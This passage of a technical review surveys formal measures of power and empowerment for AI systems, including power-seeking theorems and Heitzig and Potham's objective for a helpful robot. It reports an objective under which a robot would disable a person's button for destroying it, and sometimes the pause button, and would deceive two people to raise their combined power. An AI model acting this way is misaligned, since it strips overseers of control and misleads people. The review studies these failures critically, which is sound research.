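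The theorem applies only when the environment has a finite number of states and the agent always knows which one it is in and acts optimally. In its most widely applicable form, the theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over the long run. The copy has to be exact, which irregular random events can prevent. Turner and colleagues also proved a version for any discount factor, but it needs even stricter symmetry.

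Shutdown often meets these conditions, because it is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's usual score.

The action with the most POWER is not always the best one. In an example adapted from Turner and colleagues, three villages lie along a one-way road, and a short cut leads straight to the second. An agent that enters the first village can still settle in any of the three, so its POWER is 0.75 if it is very patient. An agent that takes the short cut can settle only in the second or third, so its POWER is 0.67. But the short cut is the better route whenever the best village is the second or third, which is two-thirds of the time.

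### Whose goals?

POWER depends heavily on the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues note that if the only possible goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER.

A less extreme distribution can also give a high score to an agent that controls nothing. Suppose a sealed room gives a reward between 0.9 and 1, while a hall has ten exits that each give a reward between 0 and 1, all drawn uniformly. The room's POWER is 0.95 and the hall's is 0.91. The agent in the room has no choices to make, so its high score is luck in Barry's sense. One remedy is to subtract the reward the agent would expect from choosing at random, which reduces the room's score to zero and the hall's to 0.41.

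The theorem avoids this problem by counting shuffles of every reward function instead of relying on a particular distribution. But it gives every shuffle the same weight, and Turner and colleagues concede that people may be more likely to specify some than others. In the fork example, only two of the six orders favour shutdown, but a careful designer might always choose one of those two.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) calls this assumption "designer neutrality" and criticises it in one of his five objections to such theorems. He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, not what would happen if they used no judgement. He also objects that the theorems use simple reward functions, which leave no room for moral understanding, to model agents clever enough to overpower humanity. Turner and colleagues had already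 granted that designers try to specify good rewards, but said it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad behaviour. They also said that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and offers its refusal as evidence that AI systems can have similar scruples. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the moral objection, but a reply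 to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an AI system would do if it had the opportunity.

These objections are strong against using the theorem to predict what real AI systems will do, but much weaker against POWER as a measure. How much the bank's money would let Thorstad do doesn't depend on whether he would rob the bank to get it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the theorem's argument to decision-makers that do not act optimally, as long as a change of goal can redirect them. It also showed that the majority can be much larger than half. In an example with four end states, one of them shutdown, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the shuffles of any reward function. The paper suggests that in Pac-Man perhaps one reward function in a million would favour dying at once.

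Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects instead that the theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings. Turner and colleagues' agents, for example, add up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney lets the agent rank final outcomes in any way, and treats every shuffle of a ranking as equally likely, to represent ignorance of what the agent wants. He concludes that power is useful for most goals here too, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. One option might provide an army and another a fortune, and which is better depends on the goal. He finds the idea that power is useful more helpful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. This is plausible, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could get the one it wanted, whatever that was.

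### When other agents share the maze

The figures so far assume that the agent is alone in the maze. Now suppose that a second agent, rather than faulty wiring, swaps the lift's buttons 11% of the time. The first agent's empowerment is again half a bit, but it returns to 1 bit if the agent can see whether the buttons are swapped before it presses one. Salge and colleagues describe work by Philippe Capdepuy on agents that each try to maximise their own empowerment. In some environments, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it, while in others all the agents end up with high empowerment.

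To measure an agent's POWER, the analyst has to decide what the other agents will do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project Turner supervised, Stavrianos holds the other players' strategies fixed. A player's POWER is then the best reward it could expect against those strategies, averaged over its possible goals. For example, someone on a team project has a lot of POWER if their teammates follow orders and very little if they sabotage the work.

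Rock-paper-scissors shows the consequences. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the two players' rewards always add up to 1.

| Strategies | POWER of player 1 | POWER of player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play rock | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 plays at random, player 2 always plays rock | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both play at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When both players in rock-paper-scissors always play rock, either could win every time by switching to paper. If player 1 starts playing at random, player 1's POWER stays the same but player 2's halves, because player 2 no longer has a mistake to exploit. Stavrianos proved that in any game where the rewards add up to a constant, the players' POWER adds up to at least that constant. The sum equals the constant only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

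Stavrianos suggests that power therefore becomes scarcer as agents become more skilful. The proof supports this only when one player's gain is always another's loss. Two agents who want to leave the maze can both gain if one opens a door.

This measure holds the other player's strategy fixed, so it measures what Morriss calls ableness. Player 1 can therefore lose POWER without doing anything if player 2 learns to play better. A more cautious measure would count only what a player can guarantee against any opponent, which in this game is an even chance.

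POWER doesn't measure who can harm whom. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Michelle Li and Michael Dennis, 2023) measures power between pairs of agents. B's power over A is how much B could reduce A's expected reward by departing from its usual behaviour, for instance by taking the most harmful action available for a single step. B may be able to hurt A badly while A can do almost nothing to B, so describing each pair takes two numbers.

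Li and Dennis were worried about teams that depend too heavily on one member. They trained agents to accept less reward in exchange for being less exposed to one another, by subtracting a multiple of this power from the reward. In an invented example, two robots expect a reward of 10 if one hands parts to the other, but the robot handing over the parts could reduce its partner's reward by 8. If they work separately, they expect 7 and neither can hurt the other. If the multiple is one half, handing over parts scores 10 − 4 = 6, so working separately is better. If it is one quarter, handing over parts scores 10 − 2 = 8 and is the better choice. In Li and Dennis's experiments, agents trained this way avoided catastrophic losses when a teammate misbehaved.

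This is a narrow measure of power-over, because an agent that could help its partner enormously but could not harm it would score zero.

### Control an agent has, believes it has and can use

In the wiring example, the agent knew which button did what. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish three kinds of empowerment according to what the agent knows and can do. *Objective* empowerment uses the true transition probabilities, so it is the control the agent could have in principle. *Subjective* empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities. *True* empowerment is the control the agent can actually use.

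Suppose a room has four doors, and the agent believes that each opens into a different room, so its subjective empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the doors are locked, it can only enter one of two rooms or stay where it is, so its objective empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent can also underestimate its empowerment, like a prisoner who never tries an unlocked door because he believes it is locked.

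Wilson and colleagues show how learning increases control in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave.

| Position | Results the agent can tell apart | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 |
| In either arm | 1 | 0 |
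| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.58 |

At the start, going left and going right each give an even chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as a single action. The cue makes them distinct, which raises the agent's empowerment by 0.58 bits even though the cheese hasn't moved and no new route has opened. An observer who could see the cheese would have calculated an empowerment of 1.58 bits from the start.

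These figures depend on what counts as a result. In a standard version of this maze, the agent also senses its own position, so from the start it can distinguish the results of all three actions, and its empowerment is already at its maximum. The cue then adds nothing to empowerment, although it is just as useful for finding the cheese.

Wilson and colleagues also separate *potential* empowerment, for an agent free to take any action, from *actual* empowerment, for an agent that acts on its preferences. A footballer with the ball in front of an open goal has many options but will almost certainly shoot. An agent that always visits the cue and then eats the cheese has an actual empowerment of zero, even though it gets what it wants every time. Braham and Holler would reject actual empowerment as a measure of power because it depends on the agent's preferences, whereas their Robinson Crusoe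 has the power to watch an opera even if he dislikes it. Actual empowerment is more useful for predicting what the agent will do.

True empowerment doesn't have a formula yet. Wilson and colleagues say a formula would have to account for both false beliefs and the limits that preferences impose, and they calculate only potential empowerment.

Turner and colleagues had already given a partial answer for POWER. They point out that some sequence of actions would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their alternative replaces the best possible behaviour with the best the agent knows how to carry out. In their example, an agent faces a huge number of buttons that lead to five end states, two of which it would almost never find by chance. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient,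 the ordinary formula gives a POWER of 0.83 whatever the agent has learned. The alternative gives 0.5 while the agent is pressing buttons at random, 0.75 once it has found the three easy end states, and 0.83 if it learns to reach all five.

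## The goals a person can attain with a robot's help

One way to measure a person's power is to count the goals they could attain, such as getting to work, seeing a doctor or being left alone. Most people care about goals like these, not about how many states of the world they can reach. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a measure of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which derives most of the formula from axioms.

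The measure was designed for a "robot", which here means any AI system that acts among people. The robot has a list of goals that a person might have, and it acts so that people could attain as many of them as possible. It doesn't know what anyone wants and doesn't try to guess.

### The chance of attaining one goal

A goal is a set of states that would satisfy the person, such as all the states in which she is in the library. Her *goal-attainment capability*, C, is the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. C is 1 if she is already there, and 0 if the situation has come to an end without her getting there. Otherwise it depends on what could happen next:

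C now = γ × average of C after the next step

As before, γ is the discount factor. Suppose the library is three steps away and she is sure to arrive. If γ is 0.9, then C is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If she also needs a lift that is out of order one day in five, C is 0.8 × 0.73 ≈ 0.58.

The average covers everything that might affect her progress, including the robot's actions, other people's actions and her own mistakes. C therefore measures what Morriss calls ableness. It differs from POWER, which assumes that the agent always acts optimally.

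Under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, C depends only on how likely each course of events is, is zero only when the goal is out of reach, and depends at each step only on the capabilities the next step might bring. Under a further independence axiom, if two situations share some chance of leading to the same next state, that shared chance doesn't affect which situation is better. Together, the axioms imply that C is some kind of average, but they allow many ways of rescaling it. Heitzig and Potham chose the plain average times γ because it is the simplest.

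### Adding up the goals

A person's *individual power*, I, combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all goals

If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay, her power is log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. The axioms account for each part of the formula.

| What the axioms demand | What this forces |
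|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal has which capability. More capability always means more power. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations has no effect on which gives more power. | A sum with one term for each goal |
| Adding an unattainable goal to the list changes nothing. | A goal with C = 0 adds 0 |
| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | Terms that grow faster than C does |
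| Delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations gives more power. | C^ζ, with ζ greater than 1 |
| Power over two unrelated matters adds up. | The logarithm |

A choice of meals and films illustrates the last axiom. Someone who can choose any of four meals and any of eight films has 32 combinations, or log₂ 32 = 5 bits, which is the sum of 2 bits for the meals and 3 bits for the films.

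Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from most of the places she might want to go. The robot didn't know which place she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that a robot can learn to help from the measure alone, at least with one person, one door and a map small enough to explore completely.

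### Breadth or reliability?

Suppose one person can attain either of two goals for certain, and another has four possible goals but only a 50% chance of attaining whichever one she pursues. If ζ is 2, the first person has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power and the second has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If ζ is 1, both have 1 bit.

| ζ | Two certain goals | Four goals at even odds | Even-odds goals needed to match two certain ones |
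|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 5.7 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 8 |
| 3 | 1 bit | −1 bit | 16 |

The axioms rule out ζ = 1 but allow any higher number. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, mainly because it makes the scale symmetrical, with complete control by the person and complete randomness equally far from zero. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and each is a goal. A person who can choose the outcome has 2 bits of power. If the same outcome happens whatever she does, she has 0 bits. If the outcome is random whatever she does, each goal has a capability of ¼ and her power is (1 − ζ) × 2 bits, which is −2 bits when ζ is 2.

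This argument conflicts with another part of the revised measure, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal on the list. The person's current state therefore always satisfies some goal, which adds 1 to the sum and prevents her power from being negative. In the first example, the scores become log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for the two certain goals and log₂ 2 = 1 bit for the four uncertain ones, which preserves their order but removes the symmetry. Heitzig and Potham also chose ζ = 2 because it simplifies a related formula and links the measure to a known kind of entropy. None of these reasons shows how many uncertain options a person would accept in exchange for a certain one, so it would be sensible to report results for several values of ζ.

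The extra weight the measure gives to reliability also produces an odd result within one person's life. Suppose a woman has a 0.4 chance of seeing a doctor if she tries and a 0.6 chance of seeing a film. If her chances change to 0.1 and 0.9, her power rises from −0.94 to −0.29 bits when ζ is 2 (leaving out any goal she has already attained). Most people would say she was worse off, but the measure doesn't take into account which goal is which.

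### Combining people

A robot that makes one person more powerful may make someone else less powerful. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) placed a simulated assistant in grids with a user and a bystander, and tested two kinds of assistant that could freeze the bystander. One that worked out the user's goal and helped with it disempowered the bystander in 96% of the grids, while one that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27%. This second assistant had no reason to freeze the bystander, because its calculations already treated the bystander's movements as random, but it still obstructed the bystander in other ways.

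Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's individual power into one number:

P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people

The parameter ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. If ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give P = −log₂ (⅛ + ⅛) = 2. If one has 6 bits and the other 0, P = −log₂ (1/64 + 1) = −0.02, although the total is still 6 bits. Even two people with only 1 bit each give a slightly higher value, P = 0.

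Several of the axioms are like those for individual power: it doesn't matter who has which score, and someone whose power is the same in two situations doesn't affect which is better. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the group leaves P unchanged, so a person's contribution to P must shrink to zero as her power grows. The formula also requires one of two further axioms. The first is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as the stronger one stays at least as strong. The second is that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

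The axioms allow any ξ above zero. The 2025 paper recommended a value of at least 1, to protect a person's last bit of power, and used 1. The table shows the effect of this choice. Its second column gives the power that two equally powerful people would need to match a pair with 6 and 0 bits. The third column covers a case in which everyone starts with 1 bit and one person loses it.

| ξ | Equal power that matches 6 and 0 bits | How many other people could gain without limit and still not make up for the loss |
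|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.69 bits each | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 bits each | 0 |
| 1 | 0.98 bits each | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 bits each | 3 |
| 20 | 0.05 bits each | about a million |

Heitzig and Potham defend such strong aversion with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. But with ξ = 1, the gains of just two people can outweigh the loss of another person's last bit. If three people have 1 bit each, taking one person's bit away raises P as long as the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. If a thousand others can gain, a gain of about 0.0015 bits each is enough. To protect one person's last bit against the gains of a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and P would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful person. A separate rule that nobody's power may fall below a certain level would be a better way to make a robot respect minimal rights.

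The aversion is much milder among people with many options. With ξ = 1, taking one option from someone who has a hundred is acceptable if someone else with a hundred gains two, or someone with two hundred gains five.

P also falls whenever another person joins the group, unless that person is all-powerful. If each person has 3 bits, P is 3 for one person, 2 for two people and 0 for eight. P therefore can't be used to tell whether people in a large town have more power than people in a small one. Dividing the sum by the number of people before taking the logarithm would fix this, since any number of people with 3 bits each would then score 3. However, this change would violate the axiom about the all-powerful newcomer.

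### Measurement or value judgement?

Observation can't settle the value of ξ, just as it can't settle the weights on taxes and foreign policy, because ξ expresses how much someone cares about inequality. Heitzig and Potham call ξ a normative parameter and concede that some of their axioms may look extreme.

This is acceptable in an objective for a robot, which has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss somehow, and simply adding up the bits would also be a value judgement. But it makes P a poor description of a society. A low P may mean that a ruler has taken away everyone's options, or that a famine has done so and nobody rules. Anyone who wants to know who holds power should look at the individual scores and also measure people's power over one another, which Heitzig and Potham left for later work.

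### Power the robot keeps

Only people's power counts towards P, so the robot may gain power faster than anyone it helps. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches, and each switch controls some feature of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The robot hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay the next box. Its power therefore grows faster than the person's, although it isn't trying to gain any.

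The robot's objective is based on P over the whole future, with less weight on later periods and extra weight on periods when P is low. This gives the robot a reason to protect itself. Suppose a person has one button that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. Each button adds to what she can do, but destroying the robot would permanently end its help. Heitzig and Potham calculate that in most cases the robot would leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button. It might also disable the pause button if she used it too often or depended heavily on the robot's help.

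Someone who believes that people should always be able to shut down an AI system will see this as a serious fault. The formula treats being able to destroy the robot as just another goal, but in practice that ability may be what stops the robot from making all the others unattainable.

### From attaining goals to empowerment

Heitzig has also helped to connect individual power with empowerment, the information that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a quantity that lies between the two. *Goal revelation* is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If G is the goal she is pursuing and T is the path, meaning the whole sequence of states, then

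revelation = H(G) − H(G | T)

where H is entropy, as before. If she has four equally likely goals and the path always shows which one she was pursuing, revelation is 2 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a chain of inequalities:

floor B ≤ revelation ≤ information her actions carry into the path ≤ empowerment

The floor B is a number calculated from individual power. Suppose an observer always guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal she attained. If she usually attains what she pursues, most guesses are right, so the path must reveal a good deal about her goal. An older result, Fano's inequality, turns the success rate into bits. With N equally likely goals and c = 2^I / N,

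B = log₂ N + c log₂ c + (1 − c) log₂ (1 − c) − (1 − c) log₂ (N − 1)

when I is at least zero, and B is 0 otherwise. If ζ is 1 and there is no discounting, c is simply her average chance of success. With two goals and a 0.9 chance of attaining either, B is 0.53 bits.

The second inequality holds because her goal can affect the path only through her actions. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over every way she could act, including the way she does act. The proof of the lower bound also assumes that no path satisfies two goals and that no goal is satisfied at the start, so it drops Heitzig and Potham's rule that every state must belong to a goal.

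The chain requires only B to be less than empowerment. Individual power can be larger than both.

### Influence over things nobody wants

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. A person can have high empowerment and no chance of attaining any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine someone who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. The robot can either let her open the doors or let her flip seven switches unrelated to her goals.

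| | Switches work, doors don't | Doors work, switches don't |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining each goal | 0 | 1 |

With the switches, she has eight choices at each of three steps (flip one of the seven or do nothing), so there are 8³ = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits. With the doors, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay out, so there are only 13 paths. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. Adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit.

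A path can also reveal a person's goal without her attaining it. Suppose she has two buttons, each of which brings about a different goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each button brings about the other goal, revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out what she wanted. But she never gets it, so both capabilities fall from 0.9 to 0.

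This second result assumes that she keeps pressing the same buttons. Her empowerment stays the same, as it did for the lift with swapped buttons, but individual power measures what she will manage to do given what she knows.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and every outcome was a goal. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27, while individual power (with ζ = 1) averaged 1.23.

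| | Empowerment and revelation | Revelation and floor |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the best of the 50 states | 57.8% | 41.8% |
| Put a pair of states in the same order | about 88% | about 81% |

The floor rises with individual power, so the last column also shows how well individual power agrees with revelation in these environments. Two unrelated measures would pick the same one of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the agreement on the best state is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they liken it to a coin flip. When the measures disagreed, the state with the highest floor usually still ranked high for revelation, and it was in the top tenth in 88% of environments. The measures would probably agree less often in a real system, because these environments contained no useless switches or swapped wires, and agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

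Individual power is hard to observe in practice because it depends on how well a person would do at goals they aren't pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived another floor, which a company could calculate from records of how people use its system. It compares how often users attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose every session ends with exactly one of four goals attained, so the chance rate is 25%. If users get what they want 80% of the time, the floor is 0.96 bits, and at 25% it is zero. But if they never get what they want, it rises again to 0.42 bits, because the goal attained then rules out one of the four they could have wanted. Anyone using this floor to check whether people are losing power should also look at the success rate.

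### Who writes the list of goals?

The switches are useless only because they are not on the list of goals. If the seven switches control the lights and the heating, and turning on each one is added as a separate goal, the person's individual power is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits when the switches work and log₂ 4 = 2 bits when the doors work. Individual power is now higher with working switches, as empowerment was. The example is therefore a good objection to empowerment only if the list of goals is trustworthy.

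The list can also distort the measure by dividing some goals more finely than others. Suppose a robot can take someone either to a clinic or to a library with ten books. If the list contains "be at the clinic" and "be at the library", the two trips give her equal power. If it instead contains "be at the clinic" and a separate goal for reading each book, the library trip gives her log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and the clinic trip gives her 0. Dividing every goal into ten would not change the comparison, because it would add 3.32 bits to both trips.

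Dahl's example of the two fathers raised the same difficulty, since items can be counted only after someone has decided what counts as one item. Weighting every goal on the list equally still leaves that decision to whoever wrote the list.

Heitzig and Potham suggest making every state in the robot's model a goal, so nobody has to write a separate list of goals. But a model that includes each book in the library and treats the clinic as a single place would produce the same distortion.

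They also consider giving more weight to more plausible goals, or letting the robot learn which goals a person really has. With suitable weights, the ten books could count for no more than the clinic. But the more the weights follow what she wants, the less she appears to lose when someone takes away an option she wouldn't have chosen. Braham and Holler's Robinson Crusoe would lose hardly any power if his opera recording disappeared, even though he could do one thing fewer.

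If a robot has any say in which goals are on the list, it might also raise its score by choosing ones that are easy to attain, without helping anyone.

### Who is the person in the robot's model?

A person's score also depends on how the robot expects her to behave. Suppose she has to pick one option from a menu where each option attains a different goal, and she is 20 times as likely to pick the one she wants as any other particular option. With ζ = 2, her power is as follows.

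| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one she wants | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 bit | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.32 bits | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 0.53 | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 0.17 | 6.64 bits | 1.50 bits |

Empowerment keeps growing as the menu gets longer, while individual power is highest at 19 options. This is an advantage of Heitzig and Potham's measure, since a menu can be too long to use. But if the robot wrongly believes the person is only six times as likely to pick the right option as any other, it will offer her five options. Her real power will then be 1.80 bits instead of a possible 2.40. She may never learn that there were other options, and the robot's calculation won't show that she has lost anything.

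The same allowance for mistakes can lead a robot to check an order before it acts. Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done, presses the wrong button 10% of the time, and discounts each step of delay by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, her capability for each task is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever her answers conflict, her capability is 0.964. Asking twice gives 0.958, slightly less than asking once, because of the extra delay. The 2025 version of the calculation had the robot ask twice but left out the delay in the final, successful round.

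Heitzig and Potham describe a more troubling case, which involves what people believe about one another. Two people, each with one goal, can either cooperate or not. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, the cooperator's chance is 1/3 and the other person's is 1. If neither does, each has a chance of 1/6. Each person therefore does better by doing the opposite of what they expect the other to do.

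When both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other refuses. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is then −log₂ (9 + 1) = −3.3. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will refuse, both cooperate and P rises to −log₂ (16/9 + 16/9) = −1.8. A robot that maximised P would therefore deceive them both. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this would be undesirable, since the robot would deceive people only when doing so increases their combined power. But both people would be acting on something the robot made up, and the deception lowers the chance of success of the person who would have refused. To discourage deception, Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty from the robot's reward for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot expects them to do.

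## A person who follows an AI adviser

The robot in Heitzig and Potham's example can deceive two people just by talking to them. Researchers have long debated whether an AI system that could only talk would be safe, since people could always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that being free to ignore one message does not keep a person safe over a long relationship. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can no longer work out the route alone.

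### How reliance grows

In Oberman's model, the person and the adviser meet in rounds. In each round the person follows the adviser's message with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. ε is therefore the share of behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes from round to round:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance, for instance by flattering the person, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. Growth slows as ε rises because less of the person's behaviour is still independent.

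If every message has an η of 0.1 and nothing fades (δ = 0), independent behaviour shrinks by a tenth each round, so ε after t rounds is 1 − 0.9ᵗ. If δ is 0.05 instead, ε settles at η/(η + δ) = 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, where growth and fading balance.

| Rounds | ε without fading | ε with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

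With these figures, reliance builds faster than it fades. ε passes one third in the fifth round, but after reaching two thirds, it takes 14 rounds without reliance-building messages to fall below one third.

Oberman deliberately leaves the quality of the advice out of the formula, because he wants results that hold however good or bad the advice is. But a driver whom the assistant sent down several dead ends would presumably start checking again, so the model probably overstates how much people could come to rely on a bad adviser.

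A little evidence suggests that reliance grows over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year, and their average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20. That is a small rise near the bottom of the scale, and a before-and-after comparison can't show that using AI caused it.

### Two measures that are not mirror images

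Oberman measures the person's power by what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. For a given aim, the guarantee is the best average result the person can secure if the adviser always sends the messages worst for that aim. In his simplest example, the person chooses each round between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy one, worth 0. Without the adviser, they would always do the hard task. The worst adviser always recommends the easy one, so the guarantee is 1 − ε per round, or one third when ε is two thirds.

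The adviser's power is the largest change it could make in the probability of any event, relative to the person's default course, which is what they would do with no adviser. Here it can raise the probability of the easy task from 0 to ε, so its power over one round is ε. Oberman points out that this is Dahl's idea of power, with the default course as the baseline.

The two numbers add up to 1 in this example, but they usually don't. Suppose one adviser has a 0.3 chance of changing which brand of tea someone buys, and another has a 0.3 chance of making someone quit their job. The advisers have equal power over their respective choices, because the measure counts only the change in probability. But the tea drinker's guarantee hardly falls if they don't much mind which tea they drink, while the employee could lose 30% of the value of the job. The asymmetry is intentional, because an adviser's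 ability to wreck someone's plans is a threat and ought to count as power, whereas the ability to wreck one's own plans is rarely much use.

Oberman sets four conditions for an acceptable measure in this setting:

- It must not depend on an assumption about which goals are likely, since the person already has their own.
- It must reflect the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes happen to be.
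- It must be zero when the messages have no effect, and must match the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies.
- It must allow subtraction, so that an analyst can state how much the person has lost.

He rejects POWER because it fails the first two conditions. He rejects empowerment because a loss measured in bits doesn't show what the person can no longer get. Of his own measures, the adviser's power meets the third condition and the person's guarantee meets the fourth.

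The second condition causes some trouble for the guarantee too. Someone locked in a library who only wants to read has a perfect guarantee for that aim but no power to leave. Oberman's full measure avoids this by listing the guarantee for every possible aim, including going for a walk. But when he needs a single number, he uses the person's own aim, so luck can affect the result again.

### Doing at least as well for every possible aim

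Oberman compares whole lists of guarantees using a dominance order, the same cautious rule under which neither of the two senators ranked above the other on taxes and foreign policy. One position ranks above another only if it does at least as well for every possible aim. Someone with a bus pass and a bicycle ranks above someone with only a bus pass, because they can do everything the other person can and more. The order doesn't rank a wealthy person who can't leave the house against a poor person who can travel, because the first would do better at collecting paintings and the second at seeing the sea.

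We can also state the order in terms of the futures each person could bring about. If the first person can bring about every future the second can, the first can do at least as well whatever the aim. The second does better for at least one aim if they can bring about a future that the first can't.

A measure that never falls when a person gains options can't reverse a ranking made by the dominance order. Oberman counts both POWER and empowerment among such measures, though they may disagree about two positions that the order leaves unranked. A result proved for the dominance order therefore holds for all such measures, which makes up for the many pairs of positions the order can't rank.

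### What more reliance does to the guarantee

Oberman proves that, for every aim, relying more on the adviser either lowers the person's guarantee or leaves it unchanged.

The proof shows that an adviser with more influence can imitate one with less. Suppose ε is 0.6 for one adviser and 0.4 for another. The first can send the second's messages two thirds of the time and otherwise recommend whatever the person was about to do. The person then follows the second adviser's messages 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 of the time and their own plan the rest of the time. The first adviser can therefore do anything the second could, including the worst thing the second could do.

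The proof needs two assumptions. The first, which Oberman calls Echo, is that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. This is realistic for a chatbot, but it would be false for an adviser that could recommend only one action. If that adviser did better when the person chose something else, relying on it more would make it less able to achieve its goal.

The second assumption is less realistic, because it requires a person who doesn't follow a message to act without using anything they learned from it. A real driver who hears "leave the motorway here" might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. Oberman shows that such a person's guarantee is at least as high as the model's, and no higher than what they could achieve alone, because the worst adviser need not reveal anything useful. Nobody has yet proved whether their guarantee also falls steadily as ε rises.

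Oberman's general limit on the loss is ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the most anyone can get is 10, and an ε of 0.05 limits the loss to 5. In the example of the two tasks, the actual loss would be only 0.5. At an ε of 0.1 the limit reaches 10, which no loss could exceed anyway.

The limit is so loose because it has to cover mistakes with lasting consequences. If an adviser whose ε stays at 0.05 keeps recommending an irreversible step, the person has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of avoiding it for 50 rounds.

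### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

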